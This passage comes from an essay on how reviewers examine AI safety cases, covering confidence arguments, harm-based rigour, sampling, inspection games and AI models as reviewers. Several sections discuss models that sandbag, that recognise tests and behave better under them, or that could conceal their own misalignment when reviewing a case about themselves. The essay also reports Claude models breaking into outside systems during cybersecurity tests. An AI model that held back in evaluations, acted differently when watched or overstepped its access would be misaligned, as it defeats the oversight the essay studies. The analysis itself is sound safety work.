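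The method is appealing because nobody has to invent a probability, but it counts every doubt equally. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* notes that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. With one doubt listed for each component of the four-component example, confirming S takes half a day and moves the score from 0|4 to 1|4. Confirming T takes 20 days and moves the score by the same amount, although perfect knowledge of T is worth more than a hundred times as much as perfect knowledge of S. A reviewer who wanted a good score quickly could reach 3|4 in 25.5 days by checking everything except T.

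The score also depends on how hard the team looked for doubts. A team that thinks of three doubts and resolves them all reports 3|3, while a team that thinks of fifteen about the same system and resolves twelve reports 12|15. The list of doubts is a useful record of what the developer considered, but the score is a poor guide to where reviewers should spend their next day.

Confidence arguments are more specific about where a doubt applies. Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon proposed them in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011). They thought safety cases had become hard to follow because developers mixed the reasons the system is safe with the reasons to trust those reasons. They suggested keeping the safety argument short and attaching separate confidence arguments to particular links in it. A link might join a claim to the claims below it,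 a claim to its evidence, or a part of the argument to the context it assumes. Each confidence argument sets out what remains uncertain about its link and why that uncertainty is acceptable.

In an AI safety case, the main argument might run from "the model failed the hacking tests" to "the model cannot carry out this attack". The confidence argument for that link would cover whether the testers gave the model suitable tools, whether the questions had leaked and whether the model was trying. A reviewer can then see which links the developer has defended. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used way of drawing safety cases, now has an extension for confidence arguments. However, confidence arguments give reviewers more to read, and a long defence of a minor link can take time away from reviewing a major one.

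### Setting the depth of checking by the possible harm

Examining every component does not mean examining each one equally hard. Established industries vary the rigour with the harm a failure could do. Carmakers use the automotive safety integrity levels, which run from A to D and come from the standard ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- severity, from 1 for light or moderate injuries to 3 for injuries that people may not survive;
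- exposure, from 1 to 4, for how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous;
- controllability, from 1 if almost any driver could avoid the harm to 3 if many could not.

The standard gives the level in a lookup table, but adding the three ratings produces the same answer. A total of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below that, the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough. These examples are invented:

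| Fault | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering locks in everyday driving | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Steering turns heavy in everyday driving, but most drivers cope | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Steering locks, but only in a situation drivers rarely meet | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |
| A jolt in everyday driving causes light injuries, but most drivers cope | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | A |

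The level then determines how thoroughly people check the parts involved. For software at level A, the standard most strongly recommends tests that run every statement in the code. At level D, it most strongly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which takes far more work. Level D also requires an independent safety assessment, which level A does not, and the assessor must be independent of the development team in management, resources and authority over release.

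None of the three scales measures how likely the part is to be faulty; exposure refers to the driving situation. A developer therefore can't argue for a lighter check by expressing confidence in the component. Risk achievement worth has a similar advantage.

Setting rigour by possible harm and setting it by the expected value of each check can lead a reviewer to opposite choices. Suppose one component would cause a loss of 4 if it failed and has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, while another would cause a loss of 1 and has a 30% chance. If checking would avert the whole loss, checking the first component is worth 0.004 and checking the second is worth 0.30. A reviewer who goes by harm spends more time on the first component, while one who goes by expected value spends nearly all of it on the second. Going by expected value is right if the 0.1% estimate is accurate. But if the chance should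 have been 10%, checking the first component was worth 0.40, and the reviewer who went by harm was right to spend more time on it.

ISO 26262 lets engineers use redundancy to lower the grade each part needs, by dividing a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts that each meet level B. If T were a level D component in the four-component example, oversight (M) and the test evidence could each be level B because either one is enough. S and E would both inherit level B from the test evidence and be checked equally deeply, although E is ten times as likely to be faulty. If M and E could fail from a shared cause, the division would not be allowed, and M, S and E would all return to level D. The rule therefore requires reviewers to look for the shared causes that can change a ranking by value of information.

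Someone has to grade the possible harm before it can guide a review. Feakins and colleagues argue that hazard identification and risk assessment should precede and shape the safety argument, since otherwise a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise, which they call "paper safety". The external reviewers of DeepMind's case found no such grading, so they made their own using the automotive scales. They rated severity as high, exposure as potentially high if staff across Google used the model, and controllability as uncertain because the model might get around oversight. Together, these ratings pointed to high criticality.

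That result also shows the limits of the method for frontier AI. A car has hundreds of possible faults with very different consequences, so they are assigned different levels and receive different amounts of review. An AI safety case often has a single top claim about catastrophe, and every component necessary to that claim gets the highest level. The possible harm can justify a demanding review of the whole case, but it does little to help a reviewer choose among the components.

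### The cost, and whether AI can do the reading

Examining every component of a safety case takes a lot of work. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. It also reports Kelly's warning that reviewers who have to dig the argument out of such a document may end up commenting mainly on its presentation. Insisting on complete coverage can therefore produce a review that nominally covers every component but doesn't properly examine the argument.

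The four full checks in the example take 45.5 days. Suppose the reviewer has 20 days and divides them in proportion, so that each check gets 44% of the time it needs and finds an existing fault 44% of the time. This review is worth about 0.20, while spending all 20 days on T is worth 0.40. An assurance engineer would reply that neither review is good enough and that the developer should wait another 25.5 days for the full checks. The two sides disagree partly about the deadline. Insisting on full examination makes sense if the reviewer can delay the deployment, but a reviewer who has to report on a fixed date loses half the value by dividing the time this way.

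The newest answer to the objection that reviewing every component takes too much effort is that AI systems can read everything. Yu and colleagues tested part of this idea. They collected criteria for reviewing safety cases and wrote them as formal rules that covered each criterion, the ways a case might violate it and possible corrections. They turned the rules into prompts and gave them to four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), along with safety cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The researchers scored the models' reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and grouped the strengths and problems they saw in the reviews by topic.

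DeepSeek-R1 reviewed best, followed by GPT-4.1, and most of the models did relatively well. But the models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist or made comments too general to help the developer, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Much stronger models are available in late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what AI reviewers can do now. The choice of measures is a more lasting limitation, because a review can be coherent, useful and informative and still miss the fault that matters. To divide effort, a reviewer needs to know what share of real faults the model finds and how often it raises a false alarm, which the three scores don't measure.

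Companies already use AI to read more text than people could, and then have to choose which of its flags staff will review. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors' chats for eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 without such an explanation, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

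Even a very large search can miss material that nobody included in it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, about 2% of the total. The wider scan found no further case of similar severity.

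### When a model reviews a case about itself

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a review by Claude of the section on misalignment, the risk that models act on aims their developer did not intend. The Next Web reports that for the review, which took 24 minutes, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew.

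Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms:

- one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports";
- a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the section relied, had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data;
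- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version.

The review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the stated risk level. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, but it published the report anyway.

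This is an impressive result for 24 minutes' work. The second criticism directly concerns whether the test evidence can be trusted. Claude could compare the draft with internal records, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the same section for METR, had only the report. However, nobody outside the company can tell what Claude missed, and the published account gives no measure of how often such a review would catch a serious omission.

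The harder problem is that the section is partly about Mythos 5, which is also the reviewer. The section, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), claims among other things that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. If either claim were false of Mythos 5, the model might be able to hide the fault, or have a reason to, so whatever made the claim false could also produce a clean review.

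E holds with probability 0.80 before the review. Suppose an unrelated reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a model that held back in the tests, and never raises a false alarm. A clean review then raises the probability of E to 0.91. If the reviewer is the same model, and a model that held back in the tests would also not report it in the review, a clean review leaves the probability at 0.80. The model may be excellent at finding clerical errors, broken reasoning and omitted incidents, but its review still provides no reassurance about whether it held back.

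Claude's criticisms are more useful than its approval because people can check them. Anthropic's staff did not need to trust Claude's motives to find out whether the data-exclusion mechanism had failed. A model trying to mislead its developer might still offer a few accurate criticisms to seem independent, so a reviewer should not treat candour about small faults as evidence that there are no large ones.

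Using another model from the same company is only a partial improvement, since it may share training data and methods, and therefore flaws, with the model under review. A model from another developer probably shares fewer flaws, although both may have learned from much of the same public text. Reviewers could plant known faults in a safety case and count how many each model finds, which would give the detection rate missing from Yu and colleagues' scores. This would work well for ordinary mistakes but provide weaker evidence about concealment, because a model may recognise that it is, or might be, being tested (evaluation awareness). It could then report every planted fault and still conceal a real fault of its own.

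## Looking first for what the written case leaves out

A reviewer who examines every component of a safety case still sees only what somebody thought to include. Barrett and colleagues point to such a gap in their own cyberattack example, part of which considers only monetary harms. A reviewer could confirm every claim in that part without asking whether an attack might kill someone.

Reviewers who worry most about what a safety case leaves out would start by checking which threats it considers, what system it describes and what it assumes. A developer who had thought of a serious threat would probably have tested for it or argued against it, so the threats that remain are likely to be ones the developer missed.

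### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) expresses this view mathematically. It discusses catastrophes such as asteroid strikes and particle collider accidents, for which experts often calculate tiny probabilities. Such a figure is the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound, so it can't include the chance that the argument is wrong.

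Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. A disaster happens either when the argument is sound or when it is not, so the two probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, each term is a product:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report gives a risk of one in a million. The chance that its argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the risk if it is flawed is 1%. Then

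P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001 + 0.00001 = 0.000011

The risk from a flawed argument is ten times the stated risk. If the developer improved the system until the stated risk was zero, the total risk would fall by only about 9%. Halving the chance of a flawed argument would reduce the total by about 45%, so a reviewer should spend the time looking for flaws in the argument.

Safety engineers have reached the same formula. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider a claimed failure rate of one in a billion per use. They assume 99% confidence in the claim and a failure rate of at most one in a thousand if it is false. The risk is then at most about one in 100,000 per use, and proving an even lower claimed rate with the same confidence would hardly change this bound.

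Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than stated. When the stated risk is close to zero, however, the true risk has almost no room to be lower. The correction matters little when the stated risk is already large, since it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk argument into mistakes in the calculations, models that leave out something important, and false background theories. In an AI safety case, a wrongly recorded test score is a calculation error. If the test tasks don't resemble a real attack, the model of the threat is flawed. The belief that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use is closer to a theory, and it may not appear anywhere in the document. Reviewers can check the scores against the logs in a morning, but they can't use the logs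 to check whether the theory is right.

### How often careful arguments fail

The formula needs a rate of flawed arguments, and nobody has measured one for safety cases. Ord and colleagues collected figures from other fields:

| What went wrong | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers retracted | 0.006% |
| Papers that would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny top journals get (modelled) | 0.1% to 1% |
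| Hospital drug doses given wrongly | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results with errors in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11% |
| Errors found in audits of working spreadsheets | 88% |

The highest figure is about 14,000 times the lowest, so they don't give a usable estimate of P(not A). They also measure different things. Retractions undercount serious flaws, because a paper is retracted only if somebody notices the flaw and the journal acts. The statistical errors were mostly slips in rounding and transcription, and most of those presumably wouldn't change the conclusion.

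A rough estimate of the flaw rate is enough if the stated risk is low enough. In the one-in-a-million example, the second part of the formula is larger than the first whenever more than about one argument in 10,000 is flawed. Every figure in the table except the raw retraction rate is well above that. But if the stated risk were 1%, a flaw rate of one in a thousand could add at most 0.1 percentage points, even if every flaw led to disaster. AI safety arguments are newer than most of the work in the table and probably fail more often, but no one has counted how often they fail.

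Ord and colleagues' most relevant example is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. A key part estimated the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter at below two in a billion per year. That analysis took around 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw. The report treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it.

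Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and found an even lower limit, below one in a trillion per year. The example supports the claim that experts miss flaws in important safety arguments, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that P(X given not A) is the harder number to estimate. Error rates in papers and spreadsheets give no information about it.

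### An assumption missing from the example

The four-component example relies on the threat list (T), oversight (M), the recorded scores (S) and the model showing its full ability in the tests (E). Suppose it also relies on an unwritten assumption that the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Call this assumption C, for consistent behaviour, and let it fail with probability 0.10. If C fails, the test results and the trials that seemed to show that oversight works are both misleading, so both lines of support fail together.

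The separate probabilities of M and E remain 0.85 and 0.80. What changes is how they combine. If C holds, M holds with probability 0.85 / 0.90 = 0.944 and E with probability 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.889. The test evidence is good with probability 0.98 × 0.889 = 0.871, and at least one line of support holds with probability 1 − 0.056 × 0.129 = 0.993. The whole case needs T and C as well:

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.993 ≈ 0.804

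Without the hidden assumption, the figure was 0.871. Deployment is now worth about 0.02 on average instead of 0.35. If C failed with probability 0.11 instead of 0.10, the case would fall below the threshold of 0.80 and the developer should withhold the model.

C is as likely to fail as T and just as damaging, so perfect knowledge of it is also worth 0.40. The hidden assumption also changes what the other checks are worth:

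| Component | Value of perfect knowledge without C | Value of perfect knowledge with C | Value with C if the model recognises the checks as tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (threat list) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| M (oversight) | 0.071 | 0.40 | 0.026 |
| S (recorded scores) | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| E (full ability) | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.019 |
| C (consistent behaviour) | – | 0.40 | 0 |

Perfect knowledge of M or E becomes far more valuable because it would usually reveal a failure of C. But a reviewer is likely to check oversight and test performance by running more tests. If the model recognises these tests too, they can catch only ordinary faults and are worth less than before anyone thought of C. A reviewer could spend 45.5 days on the four listed components, find nothing wrong and still face a one-in-ten chance that the case fails.

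The calculation favours looking for omissions first, because a reviewer who thinks of C on the last day has no time to redesign the checks. But this result depends on assuming that C has a substantial chance of failing and would have a large effect if it did. Most unstated assumptions in a safety case are trivial, and finding those has no value.

### Trying to show that the system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and a prominent critic of safety cases, argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that someone can always construct an argument that a system is safe, whether or not it is. She thinks confirmation bias will lead engineers who set out to prove safety to notice the evidence for it and neglect the rest. In "NYTimes", a 2014 discussion on a system safety mailing list, she added that reviewers have the same bias as the people who write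 the cases.

Leveson advises trying to show that the system is unsafe, rather than safe. Her hazard analysis method begins by mapping who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. Analysts then ask which commands would be dangerous and what could cause them. She reports that one team used the method to look for ways a new American missile defence system might launch by accident, and found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as intended, so examining the components one by one would not have exposed the danger.

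The result is impressive, but it comes from the method's inventor, who doesn't say how many leads were false. Finding holes in an argument also doesn't show that a system is dangerous. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post on the same mailing list, points out that critics can nearly always find holes, and that some systems with poor arguments turn out to be acceptably safe. This matters in the extended example because the case is only just above the threshold, so almost any credible alarm would stop deployment. A reviewer who raised alarms too freely would therefore block safe systems.

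Defenders of safety cases accept much of the criticism. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) requires a good case to examine why the system may be unsafe. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson, who helped develop the British offshore regime, agrees that confirmation bias is a problem but replies that the British and Australian offshore regimes deal with it through rigorous challenge by a regulator. This reply is convincing only if challengers find what authors miss, and there is little evidence either way. In the 2014 discussion, the safety researcher Andrew Rae said it was an open question which errors reviewers are good at finding and how far they can be primed to believe that a system is safe.

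Reviewers can reduce the developer's influence by doing some of the analysis before they read the developer's version. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends this for risk pathways, the routes by which a system could cause harm. Reviewers first describe the system and its surroundings, including who uses the model, what it can access and who oversees it. They trace routes from there to each serious harm, then compare their list with the developer's and investigate the differences. The paper also advises reviewers to work individually before any group discussion, because people tend to follow the first idea mentioned.

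Whether reviewers think about risks before or after reading the safety case affects which risks they notice. After reading a careful argument about cyberattacks, a reviewer will probably think of more cyberattacks. If they list risks before reading it, they may ask whether the model could do damage through an ordinary mistake.

A counter-case takes the work further. The reviewers collect plausible reasons why the system might not be safe enough, pick the most promising and develop each into a structured argument with its own claims and evidence, as the team reviewing DeepMind's case did. For the four-component example, a counter-case might run as follows:

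- the model can sometimes tell that it is being tested;
- a model that can tell may behave better than it would in use;
- the model could have recognised both the ability tests and the trials of the oversight;
- the results therefore give little evidence about how it will behave after deployment.

Writing the third claim makes the reviewers notice that the two lines of support share an assumption. A list of separate doubts might well include "the model may have recognised the tests" under E but not under M. The developer can also answer a counter-case claim by claim, for example by showing that the oversight trials used real work that the model had no reason to think was a test.

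### Asking what a plan takes for granted

Military planners have a more systematic method. The research organisation RAND developed it for the US Army, whose long-range plans relied on extending current trends and became unreliable when the Cold War ended. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

1. Identify the important assumptions, which are those whose failure would significantly change the plan.
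2. Work out which of them some plausible event could overturn within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, events that would show that an assumption is becoming weaker.
4. Take shaping actions to keep the assumption true.
5. Take hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

The difficult part is finding unstated assumptions. Dewar and colleagues suggest asking, for each choice in the plan, what would have to be true of the world for it to be the right choice. They recommend looking for places where the plan depends on something but has no discussion of what to do if that thing fails.

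This method works well on a safety case. Measuring dangerous abilities in a sealed test environment, for example, makes sense only if the model behaves similarly outside it. A reviewer can find that assumption by routinely asking what each of the developer's choices depends on, without needing a flash of insight. A signpost that the assumption may be failing might be the model mentioning that it suspects a test. Making tests harder to distinguish from real use would be a shaping action to support the assumption, and keeping a way to withdraw the model quickly would be a hedge in case it fails.

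Dewar and colleagues applied the method to a draft of the Army's future doctrine and found 23 assumptions, 15 stated and eight unstated. In the sample they published, they considered only the unstated assumptions arguably important. One was that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective. This fits the view that the decisive assumptions tend to be unwritten, but the sample comes from one plan, and the people who judged importance had set out to find hidden assumptions.

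Dewar, the method's lead developer, reports in his later book *Assumption-Based Planning* that a typical use uncovers at least one or two unstated assumptions that are both vulnerable and "load-bearing", his later term for important. He recommends showing outsiders the list with a note that these are all the assumptions the planners could think of, because people enjoy adding an obvious one the planners missed. An AI developer could do the same with little effort by publishing a safety case's assumptions, even when the evidence has to stay confidential.

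Intelligence analysts use a shorter version, the key assumptions check. They write down their current conclusion and every premise it needs, whether stated or not. For each premise, they ask why it should be true, when it might not be, and whether the conclusion would still hold without it. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* teaches techniques of this kind to help analysts cope with ambiguous information and the limits of their own thinking. The check needs no probabilities or special notation, so a reviewer with only a few days can use it. Unlike RAND's method, it doesn't include a plan for monitoring the assumptions.

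### Producing evidence instead of verifying claims

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, rather than on checking the written case. She regards verifying companies' claims as valuable but premature, because most of the claims are too vague to confirm or refute and no company has published a set that covers all the important questions. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

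The investigations Cotra has in mind resemble ordinary science. Investigators would form hypotheses about risk, decide what would count as evidence and look for inventive ways to get it. They would publish as much of that evidence as possible so that others could judge it. She expects this to help competing companies learn from one another, let outside scientists take part and make it easier to tell which evaluators are good.

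Her proposal has an advantage over reviewing a single case. Many safety cases probably depend on models behaving similarly in tests and in use, so a good investigation of whether they do would benefit all of those cases. A reviewer working on one case would have to study the question again or take the answer on trust.

But a board deciding next month whether to release a model needs someone to examine the argument it has been given. Open-ended research may not produce an answer in time, and it needs access that companies may not give. Cotra's argument is also strongest while safety claims remain vague. If companies started making precise claims about specific models, as DeepMind has partly done, verifying them would become more useful.

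### When to stop looking

A search for what a safety case leaves out has no natural end, because someone can always imagine another way for a system to fail. For example, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists as a defeater the possibility that employees who keep using AI agents will change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways, which casts doubt on the claim that the developer has identified all the residual risks. The paper rates this doubt as high and leaves it open, since better evidence or arguments can't resolve it. Dewar and colleagues likewise accept that planners can't know when they have found every assumption.

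Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, would end the search only when no new information could change the assessment, which is the indefeasible confidence that Assurance 2.0 aims for. This describes the goal well but doesn't help a reviewer recognise when the case has reached it. A reviewer who can't think of any more problems may have found them all or may have just run out of ideas.

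Ord and colleagues would stop reviewing when the probability of a flaw in the argument, multiplied by the risk given a flaw, is small enough for the stakes. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case limits the risk to one in ten million per year. If one such argument in a thousand is flawed, the yearly risk given a flaw would have to be below one in 10,000. A developer would need a separate argument for that figure.

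A second, independent argument can reduce the chance that a safety case contains no sound argument. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, that chance rises to about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. A second argument for an AI model's safety therefore helps much less if it also depends on C.

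RAND's method limits the search by importance and by time. Planners ignore assumptions whose failure wouldn't change the plan, and those that nothing plausible could overturn within the period the plan covers. They carry the list forward to the next round, and over several rounds they should find most of the important assumptions. AI developers write new safety cases often enough for this to work, but later rounds are little help if an assumption missed in the first one leads to a catastrophe.

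Comparing two independent lists of pathways to harm gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Ecologists use similar arithmetic to estimate animal populations. Suppose the developer lists 20 pathways and the reviewer, working separately, lists 15, of which 12 are on both lists. The reviewer found 60% of the developer's pathways. If the reviewer also found 60% of all pathways, there are 25 in total. The two lists together contain 23, so two are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both sides may overlook the same unusual threats.

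A reviewer can also use value of information to decide when to stop searching, which is when the next day would be better spent elsewhere. In the extended example, suppose five days of searching have a 30% chance of exposing a failure of C, if there is one. The search is worth 0.10 × 0.30 × 4 = 0.12, or 0.024 per day, compared with 0.020 per day for checking T. If the reviewer finds nothing, the probability that C fails drops to about 0.072. Five more days of searching would then be worth 0.017 per day, so the reviewer should turn to T. The 30% is a guess, but the value of further searching is likely to fall in other cases too, because reviewers tend to find the most noticeable omissions early. This supports searching first and stopping fairly soon.

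Sometimes reviewers stop searching because they have found a gap. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case suggests that reviewers in closer contact with the developer could reject a case on faults they find early and ask for the missing analysis before spending more time on the case.

Bishop and colleagues would manage some of the remaining doubt by deploying the system cautiously. If assessors are initially 80% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 per use, about 1,000 uses without an accident lower the upper bound on the risk to one in 10,000. The method suits faults that could appear on any use. A model that behaves well until it has an unusual opportunity to do harm could complete those 1,000 uses without showing any sign of the problem, so a clean record provides the least evidence about assumptions like C.

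## Choosing part of what is checked at random

A developer who knows how reviewers choose their checks can often work out which parts of a safety case nobody will examine. If reviewers always rank components by value of information, for example, the developer's staff know that the lowest-ranked ones will not be checked and may take less care over them. Financial auditors have the same problem. The international auditing standard on fraud, *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), requires auditors to make some of their choices unpredictable, because people who know the usual procedures can hide fraud more easily. Its examples include visiting a site unannounced and testing accounts that auditors would normally consider too small to matter.

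Random selection also lets a reviewer draw conclusions about items nobody has examined. Auditors who pick the transactions that look riskiest will probably find more errors than average, so they can't assume the rest contain errors at the same rate. *AS 1105*, a standard from the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), bars auditors from projecting results from hand-picked items to the whole population. They can project from a representative sample, in which every item had a chance of selection. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* gives the example of an auditor who examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is a twentieth of the items, so the auditor projects an overstatement of $60,000 for all 1,000.

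### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a safety case has 40 components, two of which are faulty, and a reviewer examines 10 at random. Thirty components are outside the sample, so the first faulty one escapes with probability 30/40. If it does, 29 of the other 39 components are also outside, and the second faulty one escapes with probability 29/39. The chance of missing both is

30/40 × 29/39 ≈ 0.56

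The reviewer would have to examine 31 of the 40 components to bring that chance down to 5%.

Sampling works better on large collections, such as test transcripts. If a share *p* of the transcripts is faulty, the probability that a random sample of *n* contains no faulty ones is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault rate of 1% and a sample of 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A reviewer who reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts and finds nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%, because at any higher rate a sample with no faults would occur less than one time in twenty.

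As a rule of thumb, if *n* randomly chosen items are all clean, the rate of problems is probably below 3/*n*. After Anthropic's bioweapon filters lapsed, its staff read 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts and found nothing clearly concerning. By this rule, the rate of concerning transcripts in that group could still have been almost 10%. Showing that a rare and catastrophic behaviour occurs in fewer than one conversation in ten million would take about 30 million clean conversations, far more than people could read.

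These figures hold only if the reader recognises every fault. PCAOB guidance warns that auditors can overlook errors in the documents they examine, and that examining every document would not prevent this. If a reader notices only half the faults, finding none in 300 transcripts implies a rate below about 2%, not 1%.

A sample of transcripts is much weaker evidence about an assumption that all the transcripts share. Take the assumption that the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested (C). If C is false and the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the test transcripts will look clean whether the reviewer samples 300 or 300,000. The reviewer can correctly conclude that the model rarely misbehaves in such tests, but this doesn't support C. An assumption is also a single component that is either true or false, so it has no fault rate of its own. A reviewer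 who randomly draws 10 components out of 40 has a 75% chance of missing it, so it makes no sense to rely on random selection to check an assumption that the reviewer already suspects the safety case depends on.

### A small inspection game

Game theorists model the problem of the predictable reviewer as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following rules that they have an incentive to break. Von Stengel (2014) lists arms control, tax audits and fare evasion among the applications. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat these games as an extension of statistical testing to cases where the person being inspected can manipulate the data.

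Suppose a developer could benefit from leaving a weakness in either of two components, and the reviewer has time to examine only one. The table gives the developer's payoffs, with leaving no weakness worth 0.

| Where the developer leaves a weakness | Reviewer examines component 1 | Reviewer examines component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Component 2 | 1 | −2 |

Let *q* be the probability that the reviewer examines component 1. On average, the two weaknesses are worth

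component 1: 3(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 3 − 5*q*

component 2: *q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 2

These are equal when 8*q* = 5, so *q* = 0.625. Each weakness is then worth −0.125 to the developer, who does better to leave neither. Any *q* between 0.60 and about 0.67 also makes it better to leave neither.

If the reviewer always examined component 1, where the temptation is greater, the developer could gain 1 from a weakness in component 2. Tossing a fair coin doesn't work either, because a weakness in component 1 would then be worth 0.5 to the developer on average. The reviewer has to examine component 1 more often than component 2, but not so often that the developer gains by neglecting component 2.

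The developer can know the odds that each part will be checked, as long as nobody outside the review team knows which parts were drawn. In a related game, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. Von Stengel describes how the inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a random strategy, but only while some inspections remain. Reviewers who examine the same developer several times a year would therefore be wise to keep some review days in reserve.

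Deterrence also depends on how thorough the checks are and how large the penalty is. If an examination catches a weakness only 80% of the time, no value of *q* deters both weaknesses, because the reviewer would have to examine component 1 with probability above 0.75 to protect it and below 0.58 to protect component 2. Raising the penalty from 2 to 3 would solve this, since any *q* between about 0.63 and 0.69 would then deter both.

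Choosing at random lowers the expected value of a review, because the reviewer sometimes skips the most valuable check. In the four-component example, deploying without a review is worth 0.354. A reviewer with 20 days does best by spending them all on the threat list (T), which adds 0.40, for a total of 0.754. If the reviewer instead examines T with probability 0.8 and oversight (M) with probability 0.2, the review adds 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.071, or 0.334, on average, for a total of 0.688.

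Choosing at random therefore lowers the total by 0.066 if the developer would have looked after M anyway. But a developer who knows that nobody ever examines M might let the probability that it works fall from 0.85 to 0.60. Always checking T would then give a total of 0.511. Choosing at random is better if it keeps the probability that M works at 0.85 and that probability would otherwise fall below about 0.78.

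The game assumes that the developer knows about the weakness and chose to leave it there. Most weak evidence in safety cases probably has a more innocent cause, such as a hurried test or a mistaken belief, and no penalty can deter people from a mistake they don't know they are making. The game fits neglect better than honest error, because a company decides how much care to take over each part of its case. Dallas (2022), in *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, warns inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that safety may get less than its share of attention even at a company aiming for an adequate standard.

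### How auditors combine targeted and random checks

Auditors rarely rely on random selection alone. Under PCAOB rules, they individually examine any item for which they can't justify the risk of missing an error, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself, and then sample from the rest. *Audit sampling* (2023), by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, compares the methods of seven large audit firms and reports that all seven let their staff work this way.

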